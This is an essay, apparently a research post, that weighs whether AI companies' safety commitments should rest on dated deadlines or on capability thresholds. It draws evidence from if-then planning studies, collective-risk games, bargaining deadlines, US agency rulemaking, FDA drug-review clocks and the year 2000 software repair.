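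An if-then plan seems to make the cue easier to notice and the response more automatic, so that the person no longer has to deliberate about whether to act. In one experiment, some participants planned exactly where they would collect a coupon, while others only set the goal of collecting it. The planners were quicker to recognize words connected with the place, such as "corridor" and "red door", and were more likely to pick up the coupon.

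Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined 94 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages as a fraction of the usual spread between individuals. If results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 means that the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74 percent of the people who had only a goal. The effect was 0.61 for getting started and 0.77 for staying on course. These benefits are large for a technique that can take a minute and costs almost nothing.

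A much larger review, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), also found the effect. Across 642 tests, if-then plans changed people's thinking, feelings and behavior, with average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 depending on the outcome. Effects can be smaller for stubborn habits. *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption* (2022) reports that an earlier meta-analysis put the effect on drinking at 0.31, compared with 0.59 for health behaviors generally. Gollwitzer and Sheeran are authors of both main reviews, but hundreds of tests are still much stronger evidence than the handful of experiments on deadlines.

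Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects when people used the if-then format, were highly motivated and rehearsed their plans. A vague plan can be nearly useless. Someone who plans to "exercise more" if it is "tomorrow" still has to decide what to do and when, and so seems no better off than with a goal alone. Plans also add little when the action is already easy. In a study of personal projects, plans helped more when people pursued a project for its own sake than because of outside pressure.

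### Which conditions a capability threshold shares

Capability thresholds may benefit from this effect, since an if-then commitment has the same form as an implementation intention. But the experiments generally compare a plan with a bare goal, not a triggering event with a date, and many of the cues are themselves dates or clock times. In one study, participants chose a time on Wednesday mornings to work on concentration tasks. Those who wrote their plan in if-then form ("If it is Wednesday at [chosen time], then I will...") kept much closer to that time than those who simply wrote that they would do the tasks then. The research therefore favors deciding exactly when to act and what to do, whether the cue is a date or an event.

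Some cues in if-then plans resemble capability thresholds because nobody knows when they will come. In an example from Gollwitzer and Sheeran, an employee plans to phone and book a place on a safety course as soon as the list of courses arrives. The employee doesn't need to know the date because the list is unmistakable. A model giving "meaningful" help to a novice making a weapon is a much vaguer cue, closer to the goal "exercise more". A company could make its cue clearer by naming a particular test and score, but the score might measure the danger poorly.

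Many of the cues also recur daily or weekly, which gives people practice at responding, whereas a company may cross a given threshold only once. A plan may still work in that case, because if-then plans have also increased attendance at cancer screening, which people seldom need. But rehearsal becomes more important, and a company could run drills in which staff receive a mock test result and have to carry out the response.

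The employee waiting for the list will also see the cue, and can act on it without asking anyone. In an AI company, a testing team usually sees the result first, while executives decide what to do about it. When one person knows the cue and another controls the response, neither can form a mental link between cue and response. A written procedure can connect them, but an executive who reads the result can still reconsider.

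Second thoughts are probably a bigger danger for a company than forgetting. If-then plans help people overcome reluctance, but in examples such as health checks and low-fat meals, the planner wants the long-term benefit and no rival gains from the sacrifice. An AI company that delays a launch may lose customers to rivals, and some of its managers may never have wanted the policy that requires the delay. The evidence on outside pressure suggests that the plan will help less if the company adopted the policy to satisfy regulators or critics.

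The most serious difference is how long the response takes. Making a phone call takes a minute and needs no preparation, so it doesn't matter that the employee does nothing until the list arrives. Protecting model weights can take years, so a company could start as soon as its model crossed the threshold, follow its plan perfectly, and still finish far too late.

A company can carry out one part of an if-then commitment immediately: it can withhold a model from release on the day it gets a worrying test result, without any new technology. Withholding it may be expensive, but the rule is simple enough to write into a plan: if the model passes this test, the head of safety blocks the release that day. For safeguards with long lead times, the company would need earlier cues, each tied to something it could do immediately. For example, it could commit to approving the security budget the same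 week a weaker model reaches a certain score on an easier test.

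## Experiments on groups: uncertain thresholds and uncertain timing

Members of a group can procrastinate just as people working alone do, but each can also hope that the others will do the work. Researchers often study this problem with the collective-risk game, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008).

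Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they risk losing all of it, at odds they know from the start. Nobody gets a contribution back. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports that in the original experiment, the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If everyone gives €2 a round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps €20. A player who gives nothing is sure to keep €40 only if the other five make up the difference.

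Milinski's team ran the game with ten groups at each of three levels of risk. When missing the target meant a 90 percent chance of losing everything, five groups reached it and the other five narrowly missed. At 50 percent only one group succeeded, and at 10 percent none did. The failures at 10 percent were reasonable, because players who saved all their money could expect to keep €36 on average, compared with €20 if they reached the target. At 50 percent, both strategies left them with an average of €20. The groups clearly stood to gain by cooperating only at 90 percent, where saving everything left an average of €4. Half of the groups at that level still failed, although they knew the target, the deadline and the odds.

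An AI developer has less information, since it may not know how much protection will be enough or when it will need it. Later experiments tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately, and people responded very differently to each.

### Not knowing how much is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg tested uncertainty about how much a group must contribute in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten played a game in which each player contributed only once. Each player had ten cheap poker chips, which cost 10 cents each to contribute, and ten expensive ones, which cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. The main reason to contribute, though, was to avoid a disaster that took €15 from every player if the group fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their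 own, but neither was binding.

When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't change how groups behaved. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of ten groups gave too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The tenth gave 107 and had a 7 percent chance.

Barrett's theory predicts this collapse and a return to cooperation once the range is narrow enough that each chip is worth more to its giver than it costs. Here an expensive chip has a net cost of 95 cents and reduces the giver's expected loss by 15/*W* euros, where *W* is the width of the range in chips, so cooperation should return when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges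 to test whether behavior changed at that width.

| Threshold (chips) | Average total proposed | Average total given | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Result for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 152 | 151 | 98% | Eight safe |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 154 | 80% | Four safe, six with a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 117 | 55% | None had a chance |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 113 | 46% | None had a chance |
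| 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 18% | One had a 7% chance |

Cooperation returned when the range shrank from 20 chips to 10, as the theory predicted. With the wider range, where the threshold lay between 140 and 160, every group gave fewer than 140 chips and missed out on a lot of money. If all ten players had given 16 chips each, they would have been certain to avoid the loss, and each would have earned €12, only 50 cents less than players could earn by cooperating when the threshold was exactly 150. But each player could save 95 cents by holding back one chip, and the extra risk was worth only 75 cents.

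The players' promises also became less reliable as the range widened. They proposed higher totals but contributed less. Published safety policies are also promises, so an ambitious policy is weak evidence of effort when nobody knows how much effort would be enough.

Better measurement may not help until it is very good. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised the average contribution from 77 chips to 117, but no group avoided the disaster. The dividing line also depends on the stakes. With a loss of €30, it would be 31.6 chips, so in theory players can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the disaster is larger.

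Players in those games knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when they don't. Groups again had six players with €40 each and played ten rounds, but a group that missed the target now lost 90 percent of its remaining money for certain. Ten groups knew that the target was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts, from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. For the last ten groups, a student in another room divided 52 balls among the 13 amounts in any way he or she liked, without knowing why, so not even the experimenters knew the odds. A ball drawn at the end set the target.

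All ten groups that knew the target reached it, giving an average of €121. Groups that knew only the odds gave €101 on average, and two of the ten gave at least €120. Groups that didn't know the odds gave €83 on average, and none reached €120.

If a group knows only the odds, its best total is €100, which gives it a 46 percent chance of success. Beyond that point, the money the players have left is too little to be worth protecting. The groups that knew the odds came close to that total on average, so not all of this was a failure to cooperate. The further drop to €83 looks more worrying, but with ten groups in each condition, it could be due to chance.

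The first round mattered more when the target was uncertain. Groups that knew the target could start slowly and catch up. In the other groups, low first-round contributions were usually followed by low contributions later (the correlation was 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds). The group with the lowest total gave €6 in the first round and €26 overall. Among players who didn't know the odds, 40 percent said they had given less than they planned because the others gave little, compared with 3 percent of players who knew the target. Nonbinding proposals predicted later contributions less well than the first round did. If AI developers behave in the same way, one company's visible early spending on safety may encourage its rivals to spend more than a joint declaration would.

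*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### Not knowing when time will run out

All of these players knew when the game would end. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) kept the required amount fixed and made the end of the game uncertain. They put 246 people, mostly students at two Brussels universities, into groups of six and gave each person 40 units, worth €30 in total. As in Milinski's high-risk version, each player could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round. If a group collected fewer than 120 units, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing the money they had kept.

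In one version of the game, the groups knew that it would last exactly ten rounds. In a second, the computer rolled a virtual die after round 8 and after every later round, and each roll had a one-in-three chance of ending the game. In a third, the rolls started after round 6, and each had a one-in-five chance of ending the game. The second and third versions last ten rounds on average, and the players knew this.

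| | Ends after round 10 | May end from round 8 | May end from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| When successful groups reached it, on average | Round 10 | Round 8 | Round 8 |
| Players in successful groups who gave less than half their money | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Exactly half | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| More than half | 38% | 44% | 50% |

When the game had a fixed end, groups gave about 12 units a round, just enough to reach the target on time, and the successful ones reached it only in the last round. The unsuccessful ones came close but gave less in the final two rounds, when they needed to give more. Groups that didn't know when the game would end gave more in the early rounds, and the greater the uncertainty, the more they gave.

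People who might run out of time at any moment started sooner than people who knew exactly how long they had. This is direct evidence that a group doesn't need a fixed date to start acting.

They weren't more likely to finish, though. Groups succeeded least often when the game could end from round 6, in 47 percent of games compared with 67 percent when the end was fixed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but 41 groups are too few to rule out a large one. To be sure of success when the game could end from round 6, a group had to give 20 units a round for six rounds, but on average the groups gave less. If a group aimed to finish in round 8, there was a 36 percent chance that the game would end first. The die rolls were also unlucky, ending eight of the 15 games before round 8 rather than the expected five or six.

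Uncertain timing also made the burden less equal. In successful groups, fewer players gave exactly half their money, which was the fair share, and more gave less or more. Players in those groups also tended to give more when the others had given a lot in the previous round, and less when the others had given little. The correlation was modest, at about 0.27 to 0.28, and there was almost none in groups that failed or in groups with a fixed end. Reciprocity may have helped groups succeed, but the experiment can't show that it did, because Fernández Domingos and colleagues sorted the groups by success only afterwards.

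If uncertain timing is workable because players reciprocate, AI developers are badly placed to rely on reciprocity. Each player in Brussels saw what every other player had given in the previous round. A developer can't see how much its rivals have spent on securing their model weights, and it may suspect they have spent very little.

The game also made early action easy in two other ways. First, the risk of running out of time was high. Once the game could end, it had a 20 or 33 percent chance of ending each round, while in the earlier invented example even an organization biased toward the present began preparing at a monthly hazard of about 2.3 percent. Second, players gained almost nothing by paying later, since the last round was only minutes away, and this removed the main temptation to procrastinate. The experiment therefore shows that groups can act early without a date when the danger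 feels close. It is much weaker evidence about a danger that may be five years away.

### Deals struck at the last moment

Developers or governments that want to share a limit on AI must first agree on one, and deadlines can affect when bargainers agree. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found in laboratory experiments that many pairs of bargainers reached agreement only in the final seconds before the deadline. In *Bargaining under a deadline* (2003), Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth report that the details of the bargaining affect this bunching much less than they affect other aspects of the outcome. They also cite one sample of actual civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

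Gneezy and colleagues also compared bargaining with and without a deadline. One player offered another a share of 25 tokens, each worth 5 cents. If the second player rejected the offer, the first had to make a better one or end the game, in which case both got nothing. Some pairs had no time limit, while others had three minutes or one minute.

Without a deadline, 38 of 300 games (13 percent) ended with no deal, compared with about 20 percent with a three-minute deadline and 22 percent with a one-minute deadline. Each person played 25 games, so these totals provide less independent evidence than the same number of games between different people would. Time pressure also helped the player making the offers, who could wait until it was almost too late and then leave the other player with little choice. When the players reached a deal, the one receiving offers got an average of 13.3 tokens without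 a deadline, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one.

A deadline can push people to agree, but it can also make it more likely that they reach no agreement. In a laboratory, a failed negotiation costs each player about 60 cents. But if governments set a date for agreeing on limits to AI and miss it, they may have lost the pressure that brought them together.

An uncertain deadline might avoid the last-minute rush. *Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* attributes the delay to bargainers' optimism. Each side expects to be in a strong position later, so neither settles early. In that model, the rush disappears if the deadline is random and the two sides can make offers often enough, because neither can time an ultimatum for the last moment. This is a mathematical result, and the experiments by Gneezy and colleagues don't test it because they compared only fixed deadlines with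 no deadline.

### How far the laboratory resembles an AI company

These experiments used real money, but the stakes were small. Players in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues earned €15.20 on average. A company might work harder to avoid a catastrophe than a student would to avoid losing €15, but it would also give up far more by delaying a product. Small stakes could therefore bias the results in either direction.

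Most of the players were students. They were anonymous and could at most exchange numbers, such as a proposed total or a pledge. Executives and ministers know who their counterparts are, will meet them again and can explain themselves. The experiments therefore probably understate how well groups that already want to cooperate would do. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but it made no difference to players who were determined to contribute nothing.

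The experiments are too optimistic in other ways. A contribution counted as soon as a player clicked a button, so groups had no lead time to plan for. The players in Brussels also knew the odds that the game would end after each round. Nobody can give an AI developer reliable odds that its next model will cross a threshold, and none of these experiments combined uncertain timing with unknown odds.

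The players also had no reason to argue about whether time had run out, because the computer showed everyone the roll that ended the game. For the game to resemble a capability threshold, one player would have to roll the die in private, decide what the result meant and announce it to the others, knowing that an honest report could be expensive.

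## Statistical studies of government agencies working to deadlines

US law gives federal agencies thousands of deadlines, so researchers can count how many the agencies meet. Unlike the students in the laboratory, these agencies have expert staff, political opponents and tasks that take years. In these studies, deadlines more reliably change the timing of an agency's work than increase the amount. Work finished just before a deadline is sometimes worse, and agencies often miss deadlines when nobody can punish them for it.

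These studies compare rules that have a date with rules that have none, or decisions close to a deadline with decisions at other times. None compares a date with a threshold for the same task. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, mentions a case that might allow such a comparison. The Department of Energy must review some energy-efficiency rules every six years and others when best practice in the industry changes, but he does not compare the two groups.

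### How often agencies are on time

Congress often orders an agency to write the detailed rules under a new law by a certain date. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and then issues a final rule. In a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, Atherley collected more than 4,320 of these deadlines from the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in preparation. He could check 2,684 of them, covering 1995 to 2014, and found that agencies had met 47 percent of those.

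The records for the rest, almost four in ten, were too unclear or complicated to score. Atherley also relied on the agencies' self-reported due dates and resolved doubts in the agencies' favor. If a record showed only the month, he assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline was the 15th.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did far worse in its early years. Lazarus (1991), in *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law*, wrote that it had met only about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress had set. But according to his footnote, the figure comes from a 1985 report by two environmental institutes and covers every deadline in federal environmental law, including some for states and companies. Since 86 percent of the deadlines were EPA's, it met at most about 16 percent of its own, even if nobody else met any.

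Later counts of EPA's missed deadlines differ widely. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market campaign group, reviewed more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines for *EPA's Missed Deadlines Causing Widespread Dysfunction* (2016) and found that the agency had missed 84 percent of them, by an average of 4.3 years. Atherley's figures show a much better record.

| Deadlines counted | Share met |
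|---|---|
| All deadlines in federal environmental law, as of 1985 (Lazarus) | 14% |
| EPA's Clean Air Act deadlines, 2016 report (CEI) | 16% |
| EPA, deadlines set by Congress, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | 64.5% |
| All agencies, deadlines set by Congress, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | 47% |
| All agencies, deadlines set by courts, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | Nearly 80% |
| EPA, deadlines set by courts, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | Nearly 90% |

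The two recent EPA figures probably differ because they cover different work. CEI included EPA's reviews of state plans for meeting air standards, while Atherley counted rules that EPA had listed in the Unified Agenda, under any law. Anyone who quotes a single compliance rate for an agency should say what it counts.

Many of the early deadlines were unrealistically short. A third of the early deadlines allowed six months or less, and 60 percent allowed a year or less. Agencies later needed 500 to 600 days on average just to turn a proposed rule into a final one. In 1972, Congress gave EPA four years to re-examine about 50,000 pesticides. EPA thought it would need at least ten, and at one stage it was on course to finish in 2024.

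EPA's operating budget, not counting the fund for cleaning up toxic waste, also fell by 22 percent between the 1981 and 1984 fiscal years. A former official said that the water program had lost 43 percent of its purchasing power since 1981, while the number of pollutants it had to regulate rose from five to several hundred. The congressional committees that wrote the deadlines did not control the money, and many members of the committees that did were skeptical of the laws. An AI company could make the same mistake if its policy team promised safeguards by a certain date but had no say over hiring or computing time.

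Agencies met more than 70 percent of 188 deadlines in 2000 but less than 35 percent of 180 in 2011, so the number of deadlines alone doesn't explain the failures. The 2011 deadlines came largely from new laws on health insurance and banking, which required agencies to write many complicated rules quickly.

A deadline that can't be met may still do some good. In 1972 Congress set a goal of eliminating water pollution by 1985, which nobody achieved. Legal Planet's *Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?* (2019) suggests that such deadlines may have shown judges that Congress was serious, and reports that federal courts had cited the goal around eighty times. Areas that missed the Clean Air Act's deadlines also faced extra conditions, which the article compares to probation. But nobody can observe how clean the air and water would have become without the deadlines.

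Lazarus emphasizes the damage the deadlines did. Each time EPA missed one, Congress trusted it less and set stricter deadlines, which the agency also missed. Staff spent their time preparing for lawsuits and hearings, and the demand for immediate results discouraged long-term planning, which is a serious problem for work with a long lead time.

### Deadlines that someone can enforce

Agencies met nearly 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set, compared with 47 percent of those set by Congress. Part of this 33-point gap exists because most court deadlines applied to EPA and the Department of the Interior, which also met Congress's deadlines more often than average. Within EPA alone, the gap is about 25 percentage points.

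Court deadlines may also be more realistic, as one of Atherley's cases suggests. In July 1993, a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, which is dangerous to inhale. OSHA began work on a rule but made little progress. A lawsuit filed over the delay in 1997 failed, but another filed in 2002 succeeded, and the settlement required OSHA to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by the end of February 2006. OSHA met both deadlines.

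OSHA achieved very little in almost a decade without a binding deadline, then finished in a little over three years once it had one. This is a very clear example of a deadline mobilizing an agency. But the deadline was part of a settlement that gave OSHA time to do the work, and it came with the threat of a return to court. An arbitrary deadline with no one to enforce it might have changed nothing.

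The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that an agency must act "within a reasonable time" even when Congress sets no date. The chromium case shows how long that can take. Lateness is much easier to prove with a date than it would be with an undated capability threshold, although judges may still not act on it. Some courts automatically order an agency to act after it misses a deadline set by Congress, while others weigh several factors first (Sylvester, 2024). Members of Congress generally can't sue an agency themselves.

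Governments can also postpone a deadline. In December 2022, the Department of Homeland Security extended the deadline for full enforcement of the REAL ID Act, a 2005 law on identity documents.

### Whether a deadline speeds up the work

An agency that misses a deadline may still have worked faster because of it. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, used the Unified Agenda to compare rules with and without deadlines. They found that deadlines generally made agencies faster, but the effects were "modest".

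Agencies may gain some of that speed by delaying other work. Gersen and O'Connell point out that an agency with limited resources will move people from rules without deadlines to rules with them. It could then finish the rules with deadlines sooner without producing more rules overall. Deadlines were also associated with interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. An agency that uses one saves time by postponing a step that might have exposed mistakes.

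The movement of staff is worrying for capability thresholds because an AI company's other projects have deadlines. If engineers are building protections for a threshold that may be years away and a product launch is six weeks away, managers will be tempted to borrow them for the launch. A deadline elsewhere in the company can therefore delay safety work even if the safety policy is unchanged.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that Congress tends to set deadlines for the more important rules. The comparisons understate the effect of deadlines if important rules take longer to write, and overstate it if agencies would have hurried with those rules anyway.

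Politics can also distort the comparison. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws from 1995 to 2014 and rules from 1997 to 2014, found that when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, Congress was more likely to set deadlines and agencies finished rules faster. Deadlines added to the speed, but a researcher who ignored party control would overestimate their effect. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, also link the timing of rules to political feasibility and agencies' capacity. They studied only rules with statutory deadlines, so their data can help explain why agencies are late but not how long they would take without a deadline.

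In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, Lavertu and Yackee (2014) examined federal rules proposed over ten years. They estimated how deadlines affected an agency's chance of finishing a rule and the error in its own forecast of the finishing date. According to Atherley, they argue that deadlines increase delay because agencies with deadlines set overly optimistic target dates.

That and Gersen and O'Connell's result could both be true, although they sound like opposites. Suppose a rule would take 30 months without a deadline and takes 24 months with one, while the agency forecasts 18. The deadline saves six months, but the rule is still finished six months later than forecast, and anyone relying on the forecast would be unprepared. An AI company that turns a capability forecast into an internal deadline could have the same problem if managers report that the safeguards are on schedule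 because the deadline requires them to be.

### The drug-review clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide whether new drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. Since a 1992 law, drug companies have paid it fees, and in return it has promised faster decisions. By 2008, it was aiming to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. Each period starts when the company applies, so reviewers know the deadline from the beginning.

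Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The deadlines can't explain the whole drop, because the fees also gave the FDA more money to spend on reviews. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. EPA, by contrast, had received deadlines without enough money.

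No law requires the FDA to meet its review dates, but it depends on the industry for half of its review budget, which gives it a good reason to meet them. A deadline can therefore have consequences without a formal penalty.

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA drug approvals bunched just before the deadline, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. They first put the share with later problems at 14 percent for drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent for the rest. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline.

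Carpenter published corrected figures that July, with the raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the severe safety warnings printed on a drug's label, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* (2008) gives the new results, which cover 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15 percent later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

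Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on very few cases. If five of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10 and 7 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two sides also seem to have classified drugs differently, since only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's data were near the deadline, far from a vast majority.

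Another possible explanation is that drugs that are harder to assess both take reviewers right up to the deadline and cause more problems later, however carefully they are reviewed. If so, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it. The group of 226 includes both early and late approvals, so the main comparison can't settle the question. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. Based on records from the FDA's advisory committees, they suggested that deadlines may have cut short discussion late in the review.

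There is fairly strong evidence that the FDA's deadlines changed when it made decisions, and suggestive evidence that they made those decisions worse. The comparison of safety problems also omits the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner.

An AI company can come under similar pressure even if its safety policy contains no dates, because testers usually have to decide before a planned launch whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Any rush will come in the last weeks before the launch, when a worrying result is most disruptive and there is least time to check it.

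### Money that expires

Many US agencies lose any money they have not committed by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied federal spending on goods and services from outside suppliers. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year, which put nearly 9 percent of the year's spending in that week.

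Here the deadline clearly changes when agencies spend but adds little to how much they spend, because Congress had already fixed the amount. Some of the rush is sensible, since a careful manager keeps money back for emergencies and spends it when the year is nearly over. But information technology projects from the end of the year received substantially lower quality ratings.

The Department of Justice can carry unused money over to pay for later technology projects. Liebman and Mahoney found no comparable year-end surge in its technology spending, and no comparable drop in quality. This is only one department, but the result suggests that the expiry date itself causes at least part of the waste, and that the waste is not only due to agencies buying the best projects first and leaving the weaker ones until September.

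Liebman and Mahoney favor letting more agencies carry money over. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, notes in its summary of their work that this would give Congress less control and might let agency staff procrastinate more. Liebman and Mahoney think the benefits are worth those risks.

An AI company preparing for a capability threshold has to make the same choice. If its safety budget expires every December, managers may spend the money on whatever they can buy quickly and have nothing saved when a model reaches the threshold. If the money carries over, it will be available when needed, but the staff will have less reason to start on protections that take two years to build.

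## Two migrations compared: the year 2000 and the quantum computer

In the 1990s, nearly every organization that used computers had to repair its software by the same day, January 1, 2000. Today, organizations have to replace much of the world's encryption before somebody builds a large quantum computer, and nobody knows when that will happen. Both jobs involve searching old systems for a weakness and fixing or replacing whatever has it, and neither gives users anything new. Comparing them is about as close as history comes to an experiment on the effect of a fixed deadline, although the two jobs differ in other ways too.

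### A fault with a known date

In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99 to get 49. In 2000, it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, traces the fault to the 1960s, when memory was expensive and programmers saved some by storing years as two digits. Official standards then made the practice normal. A program that produced a negative age might keep running, fill a database with errors or stop working, and it was nearly impossible to predict which.

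Robert Bemer published a warning about two-digit years in 1971 and a blunter one in 1979. The US House of Representatives held its first hearing on the problem in 1996. So a known, fixed date produced very little collective effort for 25 years, much as the formal models predict. The job grew with delay, unlike the one in the simplest of those models, because companies kept selling software with the fault, including Microsoft's Windows 95.

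### The federal repair, quarter by quarter

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, took charge of the US government's year 2000 repairs. From 1997 until 2000, it made agencies report progress every February, May, August and November, according to OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998). In the first round of reports, no agency said it was behind schedule, Ferris noted in *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997).

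| Date of figures | Systems listed as critical | Share reported ready | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21% | $2.8 billion |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | $3.9 billion |
| May 1998 | | 40% | |
| November 1998 | 6,696 | 61% | $6.4 billion |
| February 1999 | | 79% | |
| March 1999 | | 92% | |
| June 1999 | | 93% | |
| September 1999 | | 97% (without Defense) | $8.34 billion |
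| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | $8.38 billion |

Most of the percentages up to March 1999 come from *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1999), testimony for the GAO, Congress's audit office. The later ones come from the White House, Computerworld and OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999).

OMB also set interim deadlines, at first giving agencies until December 1998 to finish rewriting code and until November 1999 to put the repaired systems into use. In late 1997, the White House announced that these deadlines would be moved up to September 1998 and March 1999 to leave more time for testing. Agencies missed the September deadline for 10 percent of their systems, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998). In December 1998, Representative Steve Horn, who issued regular report cards, gave the government a D overall, the same grade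 as in August.

The March 1999 deadline had a much more visible effect. In the year to November 1998, the share of systems ready rose by just under three percentage points a month. In the next four and a half months it rose by 31 points, or about seven a month. It then rose by only one point before the June report. Eleven agencies missed the deadline, but most of the government finished in a rush just before it. OMB had invented that date, and the software didn't have to be ready until nine months later. This is some of the best evidence that an invented deadline can speed up work, though in this case a deadline that couldn't be moved came after it.

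Some of the rush may have come from agencies reporting systems as ready before they were. At the end of 1998, the Department of Health and Human Services listed 54 Medicare systems run by contractors as ready. An independent reviewer found serious problems with them, and Willemssen testified that none of the 54 was ready.

The list of critical systems also kept changing. Agencies added roughly 900 systems in the summer of 1997, which probably explains why the share ready dipped to 19 percent that August. They later dropped 647 systems between the September and December 1998 reports, while the share ready rose from 50 to 61 percent. The same repaired systems would have made up about 56 percent of the longer list, so around half of the increase may have come from shortening it. But shortening the list couldn't increase the number of repaired systems, which rose from about 1,600 in May 1997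 to 6,167 in December 1999. Agencies also reported finishing more than 97 percent of their less critical systems, so most of the dropped systems were probably repaired or retired.

The repair cost three times the first estimate. The final figure leaves out replacements that agencies would have bought anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems. Congress kept paying, partly through an emergency fund, and many employees came out of retirement to work on old programs. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency's early deadlines, the year 2000 deadline came with enough money, a presidential council and quarterly scrutiny, so the date was not the only reason the repair succeeded.

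Some of the work was also late. Two weeks before the new year, agencies had tested only 30 of 43 high-impact programs from end to end. States ran most of the unfinished ones, and OMB could not direct states as it could federal agencies.

### Whether the repair was needed

Very little went badly wrong in January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Martyn Thomas, who led consulting teams on the repair, disagrees in his account, *What Really Happened in Y2K*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Y2K*, quotes much of it.

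His best evidence comes from tests. In 1997, Chrysler shut down a car plant and turned its clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system wouldn't let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company couldn't have paid its workers. A Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

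Skeptics reply that countries and companies that had spent little also had few problems. Thomas answers that they benefited from everyone else's spending. Suppliers had already corrected software they sold worldwide, and the tools for finding and fixing dates had improved enormously. In 1996, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents. Repairing a program of 300,000 lines would have cost at least $300,000 in 1996, and perhaps $9,000 for someone who waited.

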